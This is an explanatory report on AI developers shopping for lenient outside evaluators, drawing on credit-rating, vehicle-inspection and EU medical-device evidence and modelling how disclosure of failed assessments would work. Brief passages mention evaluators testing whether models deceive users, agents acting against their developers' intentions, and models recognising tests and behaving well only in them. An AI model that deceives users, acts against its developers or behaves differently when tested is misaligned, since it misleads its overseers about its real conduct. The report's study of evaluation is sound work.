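# Stopping AI developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator

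## What is evaluator shopping, and why does it matter for AI?

Evaluator shopping is choosing or changing an outside assessor to get a more favourable result. It can arise wherever a company needs someone else's approval for its product and can pick who gives it. Accountants call it opinion shopping when a firm looks for an auditor who will accept its books, and economists call it rating shopping when a bank looks for an agency that will grade its bonds as safe. The issue now applies to artificial intelligence because outside bodies test and review the most capable general-purpose models, and the companies that build those models, known as frontier developers, largely decide which bodies do this. Here, an evaluator is any outside body that tests, audits or certifies an AI system or its developer.

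Evaluator shopping is hard to prove because it is defined by motive. Companies also change evaluators for ordinary reasons, such as price, speed or specialist knowledge, so a switch alone is not suspicious. Better evidence would be a pattern, such as companies switching more often after bad results than after good ones, or getting milder verdicts from new evaluators on products they have not changed.

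### The forms of shopping

The simplest form of evaluator shopping involves only one evaluator. A company knows from reputation or its rivals' experience which evaluator is easiest to satisfy, and goes there first. Since no evaluator has turned the company down, there is no refusal to report.

Most people picture evaluator shopping as switching evaluators after a failure. Some of the plainest testimony about this comes from credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a debt is to go unpaid. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, investment banks packed loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), cut each package into slices and sought the top grade, AAA, for the safest ones. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites testimony to the official inquiry into the crisis by Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at the agency Moody's. He said that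 while he headed one CDO group, he managed to refuse only one deal, which was particularly questionable. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

A company can also apply to several evaluators at once and publish only the most favorable result. This works even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of three evaluators wrongly passes an unsafe product one time in five, and their mistakes are independent. A single application then succeeds with probability 0.2, but the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. An outsider who sees one pass and doesn't know about the other two applications will trust it too much.

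A company that expects a bad result, perhaps because of a draft or the assessor's questions, can also end the engagement before the assessor records a decision. Griffin and colleagues describe a similar practice in banking. Until the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, an underwriter that did not get the rating it wanted could pay a small contract-breaking fee to keep that rating hidden. A right to veto publication gives an AI developer much the same option. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held such a right over a review of its August 2026 risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, but did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its pre-publication review.

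Finally, a company can keep the same evaluator but limit what it tests. It can offer one model and not another, offer the model without the safeguards around it, or allow three days for work that needs three weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, writes that developers may engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals. That is sensible advice for a developer acting in good faith, but it leaves the same discretion to one that is not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a narrow scope can let a company meet a commitment in form while the serious risks go unexamined. A developer can achieve a similar effect after the test by choosing what to disclose. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if it is reported selectively.

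Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood, describes another problem with narrowing. If a developer withholds information, the evaluator can assume the worst or make its best guess. If it guesses, a developer with something to hide benefits from hiding it. But assuming the worst can make the evaluator less credible. When a project called AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind trusted its ratings less. Brundage and colleagues favor assuming the worst, at least where the company has no adequate reason for refusing to share the information, and point out that financial auditors already have standards for this.

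### Catering

In every case so far, the client switches from one assessor to another or from a broad test to a narrow one. In catering, the evaluator softens its own standard to win or keep clients. Griffin and colleagues make this distinction for credit ratings. Under pure shopping, the agencies stick to their standards, and the inflation comes entirely from the issuer's choice among honest opinions. Under catering, an agency loosens its standard to match a more lenient competitor.

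CDO ratings offered a way to tell the two apart. Slices rated AAA by both Moody's and its rival S&P defaulted more often than slices rated AAA by only one of them. They should have been safer if the agencies had kept to their standards and banks had merely picked the best grades. The researchers then examined 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' model inputs. Where Moody's model allowed ten per cent more AAA debt than S&P's did, S&P raised its own figure about seven per cent beyond what its model supported. Moody's made a smaller upward adjustment, of 3.5 per cent, when S&P's assumptions about the underlying assets were more generous. The agencies later downgraded the adjusted deals more, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect good information missing from the models.

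This is good evidence of catering in one market, although the authors call their regressions approximations and add that the two behaviours are not entirely distinct. An agency has a reason to yield only if its client can go elsewhere. Another former Moody's manager, Gary Witt, told the same inquiry that underwriters were more than willing to threaten to drop an agency to gain leverage over it. When the threat works, the client has no need to switch, so a low rate of switching is weak evidence that there is no problem.

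### Who chooses and who pays

Catering is easiest to understand where the assessed company is also the customer. Under issuer-pays, a company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that grades it. Many industries do the same under other names; in AI auditing the arrangement is usually called "auditee pays". *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) gives the standard complaint, which is that issuer-pays distorts an agency's incentives wherever the fear of losing its reputation or being penalised by a regulator is too weak to restrain it. Forbidding fees that depend on the result is not enough because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, an auditor may still believe that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that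 an evaluator specialising in them could hardly stay under such a limit.

Paying an evaluator and choosing it are separate powers, though. A company can pay into a common fund while a regulator assigns the evaluator, or it can choose an evaluator that takes no money from it. The second case matters a good deal in AI, where philanthropy supplies part of the evaluators' income. In that case, the developer's influence comes from controlling access to its models. An evaluator that wants to see the next model before release needs the developer's goodwill, and Brundage and colleagues think this may put implicit pressure on it to soften or avoid damaging findings. The pressure varies between evaluators. Buck says that Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers because it does not depend on them much.

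European product law lets manufacturers choose their assessor, and its application to medical devices is the closest precedent for AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a product meets the requirements specified for it. For some products the manufacturer may do this alone, as the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance explains. For others it must involve a notified body, a usually private organisation that the authorities of an EU country have designated for the task. Those authorities are supposed to make sure that the body's competence is checked regularly. If the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU. The European Commission states that manufacturers may choose any body with the right designation, including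 one in another country. The Commission calls the work "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest". The bodies therefore serve the manufacturers that choose them while also being meant to protect the public, a conflict that became notorious when the French company PIP was found to have sold CE-marked breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

### What an evaluator of a frontier model does

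A notified body ends its work by issuing or refusing a certificate, but evaluators of frontier models seldom do either, because of the nature of their work.

Part of that work is testing. Evaluators try to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and how easily its safeguards fail. The other part is review. A developer writes an argument that the risk from its models is acceptable, and the evaluator, who often sees confidential material, judges whether the evidence supports it. Buck calls these two parts fact generation and evidence analysis, complains that the literature keeps conflating them, and doubts that one organisation should do both. Some organisations do, as METR did in the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents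 working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions.

Someone has to decide which test scores mean an AI system is too dangerous. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) asked whether a system passes at 50, 80 or 81 per cent, but had no answer. Early in 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found no universally accepted set of criteria for frontier audits. Their example conclusion for a good audit report is the auditor's opinion, which agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. They want the auditor to state any reservations alongside that opinion.

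An actual review may give no clear answer to whether the developer passed. For example, METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold meant to serve as an early warning. The weight of a judgement also depends on how much the evaluator saw. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. The wording of a judgement can also change while the evaluator and developer talk. For an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) published a review and then an updated version that anticipated changes the company was expected to make to the report.

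This changes what shopping would look like. After a notified body refuses a device, the manufacturer can be caught taking the same device to another body. An AI developer with a lukewarm review can quote the more favourable parts. If it shops, it will probably invite a milder reviewer next time, and none of these steps need look like a response to failure. Any duty to report failed assessments would therefore first have to define failure.

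### How the worry reached AI

People concerned with AI safety raised the problem before there was much of a market for AI evaluation. In a 2023 online discussion, one of them imagined that governments would forbid developers to train or release a model past a certain point without a certificate from an approved evaluator. The person asked whether lenient evaluators would gain market share if several competed for large technology companies as clients. The person also suggested that competition might instead make evaluators stricter, because a developer that fears a public disaster wants to know its model's faults, and evaluators would compete to find the most. But the faults that are easiest to find might not be the rare and catastrophic ones.

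The replies suggested several remedies. One was to hide from evaluators which model they were testing and to include some deliberately flawed models, to catch any evaluator that passed everything. Another was to penalize evaluators heavily for anything they missed, though its proposer conceded that after a real catastrophe nobody would be left to collect the penalty. A third participant argued against relying on a single evaluator, because rival teams develop better methods, and wanted incentives to keep the competition healthy. One reply reported that people in the field seemed quite confident the race would not happen, perhaps because few groups did this work and many were on good terms with the developers. That was reassuring while the field stayed small, but it gave little reassurance about a market that newcomers can enter, and good relations with a client are a doubtful safeguard against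 leniency.

Faveri and colleagues brought the phrase "race to the bottom" to AI auditing in May 2024, but applied it to the associations that had begun to train and credential auditors, not to the auditors themselves. They feared that these associations would cut quality in order to offer certificates faster and more cheaply. Lax credentials would make lenient auditors more common, and so easier for a developer to find, though the article does not try to show that developers would look for them. It proposes a legal minimum for auditors' training and credentials, which would keep out incompetent auditors but do less about competent ones who are eager to please developers.

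In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, a large group that includes staff of several evaluators, called for standard terms of engagement to stop companies "shopping for favorable auditors" and warned that overly flexible standards invite opinion shopping. They cited the record of other industries but did not document a case among frontier developers. Such a case would be hard to document, partly because, by their account, developers and evaluators work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and the public sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was.

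The choice of evaluator is about to matter more because six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed, under a White House accord, to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord's pledges remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Will developers that are free to choose their evaluators shop for lenient ones? And would a law requiring them to disclose the assessments they failed stop them?

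## Why might free choice favour lenient evaluators, and what should disclosure change?

Repeated attempts can mislead the public even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 per cent of 10,000 AI models are unsafe. Each evaluator passes an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9, and the evaluators make their mistakes independently.

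If each developer may take one test, 600 of the 3,000 unsafe models pass, along with 6,300 of the 7,000 safe ones, so unsafe models make up 8.7 per cent of the passes. If each developer may instead try up to four evaluators, stop at the first pass and publish only that result, an unsafe model passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, and almost every safe model passes too. The unsafe share of the passes rises to 20.2 per cent.

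| Test on which the model first passes | Unsafe models | Safe models | Unsafe share of these passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 6,300 | 8.7% |
| Second | 480 | 630 | 43% |
| Third | 384 | 63 | 86% |
| Fourth | 307 | 6 | 98% |
| Any of the four | 1,771 | 6,999 | 20.2% |

If developers had to disclose their failures, the public could see which row of the table a model belongs to. The percentages in the last column come from Bayes' rule, applied here to odds. Before any test, the odds that a model is unsafe are 3 to 7. Unsafe models fail eight times as often as safe ones (0.8 against 0.1), so each failure multiplies the odds by eight. A pass multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. One failure followed by a pass gives odds of 3/7 × 8 × 2/9, or about 0.76, which is a 43 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. After three failures and a pass, the chance is 98 per cent.

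Without disclosure, even someone who reasons perfectly must assign every passed model the same estimate of 20.2 per cent. That estimate is right on average, but too harsh for the 6,900 models that passed first time and much too lenient for the 313 that needed four attempts.

If the public or a regulator then refused to accept any pass that followed a failure, the unsafe share would drop back to 8.7 per cent and developers would have no reason to try again. But 700 safe models fail their first test by bad luck, and 630 of them would have passed a second. Disclosure also has to allow for repairs, because a bare count of failures doesn't show whether a developer fixed its model or simply retested it. The 43 per cent figure applies only if the second evaluator saw the same model as the first. If developers had properly fixed half of the unsafe models that failed, only about 12 per cent of the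 models that passed on the second attempt would be unsafe.

The evaluators' mistakes may also be correlated, perhaps because they all use the same public tests or because a model recognises tests and behaves well in them. If all evaluators made exactly the same mistakes, a second attempt would never succeed where the first had failed, and the unsafe share would stay at 8.7 per cent however many attempts developers made. If they all reached the same verdict on half the models and judged the other half independently, four attempts would give an unsafe share of about 15 per cent. Correlation makes both shopping and honest second opinions less useful. An unsafe model would pass all four evaluators one time in five if their mistakes were identical, compared with about one time in 600 if their mistakes were independent.

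### Choosing a lenient evaluator first

So far every evaluator has had the same standard. Suppose instead that one is known to be lenient and passes 60 per cent of unsafe models and 95 per cent of safe ones. If every developer uses that evaluator once, 21.3 per cent of the passed models are unsafe, slightly more than after four attempts with strict evaluators. But these models all passed on their first attempt, so their developers have no earlier failures to disclose.

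Developers all have reason to prefer the lenient evaluator as long as the public treats all passes alike. It raises an unsafe model's chance of passing on the first attempt from 20 to 60 per cent, and slightly improves a safe model's chance too. A disclosure duty can strengthen this preference, because it makes a first failure more damaging to the developer. Bond issuers seem to make a similar choice. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies biased in the issuer's favour.

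The public can discount a lenient evaluator's passes only if it knows how lenient the evaluator is, and the pass rate is a poor guide to that. The lenient evaluator passes 84.5 per cent of all models and a strict one passes 69 per cent, but a strict evaluator would also pass 84.5 per cent if only about 8 per cent of its clients' models were unsafe. Telling a lenient evaluator from a strict one with safer clients requires evidence about what the passed models later did, or a second test of a sample of them.

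### Why certifiers hide rejections

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) uses a model of certification to explain why evaluators don't publish their refusals. Its main example is academic journals, almost none of which publish lists of the papers they reject.

In the model, a product is high-quality, low-quality or "abysmal", and at first neither the seller nor the buyers know which. Strict certifiers pass only high-quality products. Lenient certifiers pass both high- and low-quality products but reject abysmal ones. The seller chooses the certifier and can try a lenient one after a strict one rejects the product, though this causes some delay. Certifiers of the same type never disagree, and every certifier follows the disclosure rule it has announced.

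For example, suppose the model has no abysmal products, buyers pay 10 for a high-quality product and 4 for a low-quality one, half the products are of each kind, and the delay costs a tenth of the seller's income. If every seller went straight to a lenient certifier, buyers would pay the average, 7. But if rejections are hidden, a seller can do better by trying a strict certifier first. Half the time it passes and earns 10. Otherwise it goes to the lenient certifier, where buyers can't distinguish it from the ordinary clients, and earns 7 less the cost of delay. Its expected income is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 7 = 8.15.

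All sellers therefore try the strict certifier first. Buyers realise that any product with a lenient certificate has already failed a strict test, so they pay only 4 for it. Each seller's expected income falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 6.8, which is less than the 7 each would have earned if all had gone straight to the lenient certifier.

Compulsory disclosure gets sellers out of this trap. If buyers can see rejections, a seller can expect only 6.8 from trying the strict certifier first, so it settles for the lenient certificate and gets 7. Farhi and colleagues prove more generally that compulsory disclosure never makes sellers worse off and sometimes makes them better off. Buyers may gain or lose. In this example, they can no longer tell good products from mediocre ones by their certificates. In an extension where sellers can invest in quality, disclosure never raises quality and sometimes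 lowers it, because sellers stop trying for the strict certificate.

In the model, disclosure ends shopping by sending everyone straight to the lenient certifier, which leaves no failures to report. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that disclosure will make evaluation stricter.

The results for buyers don't carry over directly to AI, though. In the model, no certifier ever passes an abysmal product, so a lenient certificate can at worst hide mediocrity. A lenient AI evaluator might pass something dangerous, which could harm people who never bought it. The model also leaves out the luck that drives the worked example, because certifiers of the same kind never disagree, and it leaves out catering, because certifiers keep to their announced rules. Finally, it assumes that buyers reason perfectly, and Farhi and colleagues say the case for disclosure is stronger when buyers are naive.

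They also explain why certifiers hide rejections without being told to. A certifier that published them would lose clients to one that did not. A strict certifier with market power also gains from hiding its rejections because buyers then come to suspect everyone who holds a lenient certificate, which makes its rivals' certificates less attractive. An agreement among strict certifiers to disclose would not help them, since it would make them all less attractive to sellers.

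Farhi and colleagues conclude that the secrecy arises because sellers choose their certifiers, not because sellers pay them. Charitable funding for evaluators would therefore not be enough to make refusals public. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly lists selection by the audited company, along with payment and employment, as something that can compromise an auditor. Admission tests are an exception to the secrecy, but they fit the theory. Colleges, the "buyers" of students, largely decide which tests count, and the SAT long reported all of a student's scores. In 2009 its owner, the College Board, began letting students choose which scores to send. Critics asked whether it was responding to competition from the ACT, a rival test that had long allowed this.

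### Hidden contacts and second opinions

Sangiorgi and Spatt's (2015) *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* reintroduces luck. In its model, a company wants investors to finance a project but does not know whether the project is good. It can buy a rating from one agency and then, if it likes, from another. Both agencies report honestly and are equally accurate, but they make random mistakes independently of each other. The company decides which ratings to publish, and investors draw the best conclusions they can from what they see.

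If investors know which agencies the company has hired, the company stops shopping for ratings. Investors assume that any rating it bought but didn't publish is bad, because it would have published a good one, so the company gains nothing by hiding ratings. It buys one rating, from the cheaper agency, and goes ahead only if that rating is good.

If investors can't see who was hired, they can't tell whether a company with a single good rating bought only that one or bought two and hid the worse. In one possible outcome, the company buys a second rating only if the first is bad, and publishes whichever is good. Investors allow for this by paying less, so they don't lose money on average. But some bad projects still get financed, and companies spend money on ratings that are of no use to society.

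Agencies profit from this secrecy. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, where each agency could decide whether to reveal its contacts, full openness did not last if ratings were cheap enough to produce, because the second agency could win business at a higher fee by keeping its contacts private. Farhi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from quite different assumptions, which makes it more likely that disclosure would have to be compulsory.

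Sangiorgi and Spatt want disclosure of the fact that a company has obtained a preliminary rating. For AI, this would mean recording publicly that a developer has engaged an evaluator, as soon as the engagement begins. The record would include developers that withdraw before the evaluator decides, which a list of failures would miss. It would also keep more information confidential than publishing the findings would.

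Their result is also limited because the model assumes that agencies are honest and equally accurate. This rules out lenient agencies and catering, leaving a problem that disclosure is well suited to solve. If ratings contained no mistakes, there would be no reason to shop. The result also depends on investors assuming the worst about a missing rating.

People treat missing results as a bad sign only some of the time. In the experiment behind *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), buyers became much less willing to buy when sellers could have shown a certificate and neither did, and they bought less often than when no certificates existed. But when products were usually good, they bought more than 90 per cent of the time whether or not they saw a certificate. A developer with a good name might therefore lose little by disclosing nothing. In *The Selective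 Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024) found that some people partly ignored the fact that the evidence they saw had been selected. For such readers, a list of engagements would need an explanation of what the missing results probably mean.

### When disclosure discourages testing

A company that must publish every result may run fewer tests. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) examines this possibility by modelling a company that tests its product and a regulator that may take it off the market. Both would withdraw a product they knew to be unsafe, but the regulator demands more confidence in its safety than the company does.

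Suppose the regulator is inclined to keep the product on sale. If all tests are public, weak evidence of danger might persuade the regulator to withdraw the product when the company would still sell it. A company with a much lower safety standard than the regulator's therefore stops testing before that can happen, and may never discover a serious fault. If it could test in private, it would keep testing and report any fault serious enough to worry even the company, so secrecy would leave both sides better off. When the two standards are close, the company tests just as much in public, and secrecy only helps it mislead the regulator.

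The argument applies to tests a company chooses to run. If the law required a fixed amount of outside testing, a developer could not avoid bad news by stopping early, though it might still skip extra tests it would otherwise have commissioned. The argument also assumes that the company would act on a serious fault it found in private. Herresthal's example is the study of drugs already on sale, where companies have been accused of withholding unfavourable results.

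### Evidence from vehicle inspections

Vehicle inspections give the best measurements of how competition affects assessors, because garages test millions of cars against a fixed standard. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 licensed garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Because the state fixed the price of a test, garages could compete by letting cars pass but not by charging less. Passing cars brought customers back for repairs worth far more than the test. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

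The researchers counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93 per cent. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, even the unadjusted rise of 0.07 points meant that, for each extra rival, about one in every hundred failing cars would pass instead.

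Garages did not choose their locations at random, so something else about areas with many garages might have raised pass rates there. Three results make that explanation less likely. Garages that served only the fleets of organisations such as city governments and utilities, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when they had more rivals nearby. The effect of competition appeared in cars from before 2001, whose test was easier to cheat, and almost vanished in newer ones. New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did.

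In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each local market. They compared results for the same vehicles and companies before and after a new competitor arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent, so companies that gained a rival rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution near the affected stations rose by about 20 per cent.

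The effect was strongest where a monopoly gained its first competitor, and further competitors added little. That may explain the small New York figure, since most garages there already had plenty of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies compete, they found almost no effect, although there was other evidence of cheating in the city.

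Strict rules do not necessarily prevent leniency. According to *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022), Sweden designed its heavily regulated inspection market to discourage leniency, yet stations in highly competitive markets were more lenient than those with less competition. The paper's data cover 22.5 million tests between 2010 and 2015.

Testing a car is far simpler than testing an AI model, and most car owners care more about passing than about the pollution they cause. A developer has more reason than they do to want to know about a dangerous fault. Still, the Chilean result is a warning that AI may not be safe from a race to the bottom just because it has few evaluators, since two competitors were enough to cause one in Chile.

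### Can reputation keep evaluators strict?

The usual answer to these worries is that an evaluator's business depends on its credibility. If it passes unsafe models, people stop trusting its judgement, developers stop wanting its evaluations, and it loses more than it gained. Both theoretical papers on hidden rejections and ratings rely on a similar idea, since they assume that certifiers report honestly or keep to their announced rules.

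Reputation can keep an evaluator strict only if somebody discovers leniency soon enough to matter. Suppose an evaluator earns an extra fee F by passing an unsafe model and would lose future business worth V if anyone found out, which happens with probability p. It has a financial reason to stay strict only if p × V is greater than F. If p is 0.02 because unsafe models rarely cause visible harm, the future business must be worth more than 50 times the extra fee. A new evaluator that needs clients to survive may not value its future business so highly. In New York, 40 per cent of new garages stopped testing within a year, which may help explain why new garages responded so strongly to competition.

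Reputation can also reward leniency, because an evaluator has one reputation with the public, for accuracy, and another with its clients, who may prefer leniency. In Chile, pass rates began to rise at least six months before a new competitor opened, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that the existing companies were building a reputation for easy passes. Strictness can lose an evaluator business even when customers are meant to be buying accuracy. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a newspaper report that Moody's share of the market for rating commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 to 25 per cent after it raised its standards.

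The argument is strongest when the developer needs to convince someone who can tell evaluators apart and is free to refuse. In the worked example, a customer will accept no more than a 10 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. That chance is 8.7 per cent after a strict evaluator's pass and 21.3 per cent after a lenient one's, so a developer that wanted this customer would have to use the strict evaluator. But if the law lets a product onto the market with a certificate from any approved body, a strict certificate gives no more market access than a lenient one, and the developer has little reason to seek one.

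## Did manufacturers shop for lenient notified bodies under the EU device directives?

Some manufacturers probably did, but there is much better evidence that lenient notified bodies existed than that manufacturers sought them out. The EU adopted its medical device directives in the 1990s, and in 2017 it passed the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which replaced two of them. Most of the evidence dates from 2012 and 2013, when scandals over breast and hip implants led journalists, British MPs and the European Commission to examine how notified bodies worked.

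### What made shopping possible

The directives sorted devices into four classes by risk. Manufacturers could self-certify most class I devices, such as sticking plasters, but anything riskier needed a notified body. Class III, the highest, included heart valves, hip replacements and breast implants. For these, the notified body had to assess the factory and review each product's technical file. No public authority approved a device before it went on sale.

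Manufacturers could choose among about 80 notified bodies, according to *HC 163 Regulation of medical implants*, written evidence that the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gave to a parliamentary inquiry. The MHRA supervised only the six British bodies, but a certificate from a Slovak or Czech body was equally valid in Britain.

High average standards therefore did little to protect patients. If 75 of the 80 bodies had been strict, a manufacturer that wanted an easy assessment would still have had five to choose from, and could then have sold its device to hospitals in every member state.

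In defence of the system, the MHRA put the number of different devices on the EU market at more than 400,000 and argued that private bodies could specialise and add staff in a way that public agencies could not. But each manufacturer chose and paid its notified body, and competition for those fees had grown. Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association, said in *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants* (2012) that the number of bodies had almost doubled since the system began, as more countries joined the EU.

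In a submission to the same inquiry, the BMJ (2012), a British medical journal, and Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine pointed out that the law let each notified body decide how much clinical data to ask for, and of what kind, even for the riskiest devices. A manufacturer could therefore find a less demanding body without anyone breaking a rule.

### What the Commission found

People in the industry had known for years that standards varied. The European Commission consulted them in 2008, two years before the breast implant scandal broke, and its *Impact assessment on the revision of the regulatory framework for medical devices* (2012) summarises the 200 responses. Respondents broadly agreed that oversight of notified bodies was inconsistent and that their expertise was uneven, and most wanted tighter designation and monitoring. Only a few individuals questioned the payment arrangement,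 suggesting that an industry-financed fund should pay the notified bodies instead of the manufacturer they were assessing. Most respondents, including industry and the member states, thought it was too early to revise the law.

The European Commission (2012) counted 78 notified bodies and listed the oversight of these bodies among the system's main weaknesses. National authorities differed significantly in how they designated and monitored them. The bodies' assessments varied in quality and depth, particularly when they checked a manufacturer's clinical evidence, and some bodies used their existing powers, such as unannounced factory inspections, more than others. The Commission concluded that patients were getting uneven protection.

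The European Commission had heard about these differences from authorities, notified bodies and manufacturers. The manufacturers' testimony matters most here, because a company can shop for leniency only if it knows that some assessors are more lenient than others. But their testimony doesn't show that they exploited the differences. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the Commission blamed uneven supervision and uneven assessments, and did not accuse manufacturers of seeking out the weakest bodies. To address these problems, it proposed that experts from other countries and the Commission join in assessing notified bodies, and that the bodies be required to inspect factories unannounced and rotate the staff who dealt with each manufacturer. National governments would keep the final say over which bodies to designate.

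### The fake hip

In October 2012, a month after the Commission published its proposal, the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* reported on an undercover test of the system. They had invented a hip implant, the Changi TMH ("Total Metal Hip"), based on a real metal-on-metal implant that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. In its file, they clearly stated that tests had shown the hip producing potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

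Reporters posing as a Chinese device company took their fake hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. The BMJ's press release, published as Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), describes some of the replies. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, said ITC was on the side of the manufacturer and its products, "not on the side of patients". When the journalists later questioned ITC about this, it replied that it acted fully in accordance with the law. EVPU, in Slovakia, said it was prepared to "cross the line" and advise the applicant, although the rules barred notified bodies from consulting for companies they assessed. An employee of a Turkish body called certification a "money making business" in which bodies lowered their standards to attract more work. A Hungarian body said its clients rarely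 "if ever" failed.

Some notified bodies were willing to leave out crucial tests. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study, and many could not say what it should involve.

Quotes for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, plus charges for annual checks. If a specialist's time cost €1,000 a day, the lowest quote would have paid for less than three days' work and the highest for 50. Some of the gap may have come from differences in what the quotes covered or in local wages, but a body charging the lowest price could hardly have afforded a thorough review of a class III implant.

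Notified bodies competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. Those promises are the most direct evidence that they competed on leniency. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that one notified body varied its fee according to whether the product passed, which would give the assessor a financial stake in its own verdict.

The sales effort extended well beyond Europe. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012), by the BMJ's investigations editor, describes a meeting in Seoul hosted by a company called ITC in Asia. The hosts presented themselves as the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body and said they had more than 1,000 clients. "We only focus on how to help our clients," one of them told the reporters. The press release describes three legally separate South Korean companies under one umbrella organisation.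 One did the work of a notified body and the other two advised manufacturers on getting approval. This arrangement complied with the letter of the ban on consulting while offering manufacturers a "one stop service".

According to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*, the investigators alleged that an executive at SGS in Budapest suggested ways to market the Chinese hip to patients as a European product. EVPU allegedly explained how easily the company could set up a British representative and label the hip as American.

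### Did anyone certify it?

The hip got partway through the process, but there is no sign that it received a CE certificate. The press release says that it was "passed as having an acceptable design". The Newcastle account describes provisional approval, first in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Wednesday 6th March 2013* (2013), Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, told MPs that bodies in those two countries "were prepared to approve it". A notified body also had to assess the factory before certifying a class III implant, and the Changi hip had no factory.

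Hungary's health authority investigated the country's notified bodies and cleared them. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources reports in *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* that the bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little data about the device. It adds that they knew about the hip's risks and gave the disguised reporters only information that the law allowed. The authority had some interest in clearing bodies in its own country. Its findings are still compatible with most of what the journalists reported, since even when no contract is signed, a sales representative can boast that clients never fail.

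Team-NB was more conciliatory. It said the system met its objectives but needed improvement, noted that the newspaper's allegations concerned three notified bodies, and agreed to make its voluntary code of conduct compulsory for members.

### What an undercover test can show

The investigation showed that a manufacturer with a dangerous product could, just by asking for quotations, find notified bodies that promised a lenient assessment. But the journalists were posing as a manufacturer, so the investigation is no evidence of how often real manufacturers shopped around.

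The results also cannot show how common leniency was, because the reporters approached 14 of about 80 bodies and may have chosen countries where they expected to find problems. Without sending the same bodies a sound hip for comparison, they could not tell how much the toxic ions mattered to the assessors.

A sales meeting also doesn't reliably show how strict an assessment will be, because a salesman may promise a certificate that the technical staff later refuse. But manufacturers have to choose a body before they know how the assessment will go, so a body that advertises leniency will attract those that want it, even if its assessors turn out to be strict. EU law has since forbidden notified bodies to suggest in their advertising that their assessments are quicker, easier or less stringent than those of their rivals.

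The investigation also can't show whether a notified body would have asked or cared about an earlier refusal, the kind of event that a duty to report refusals is meant to reveal. No body had refused the Changi hip before the reporters took it to the next one.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

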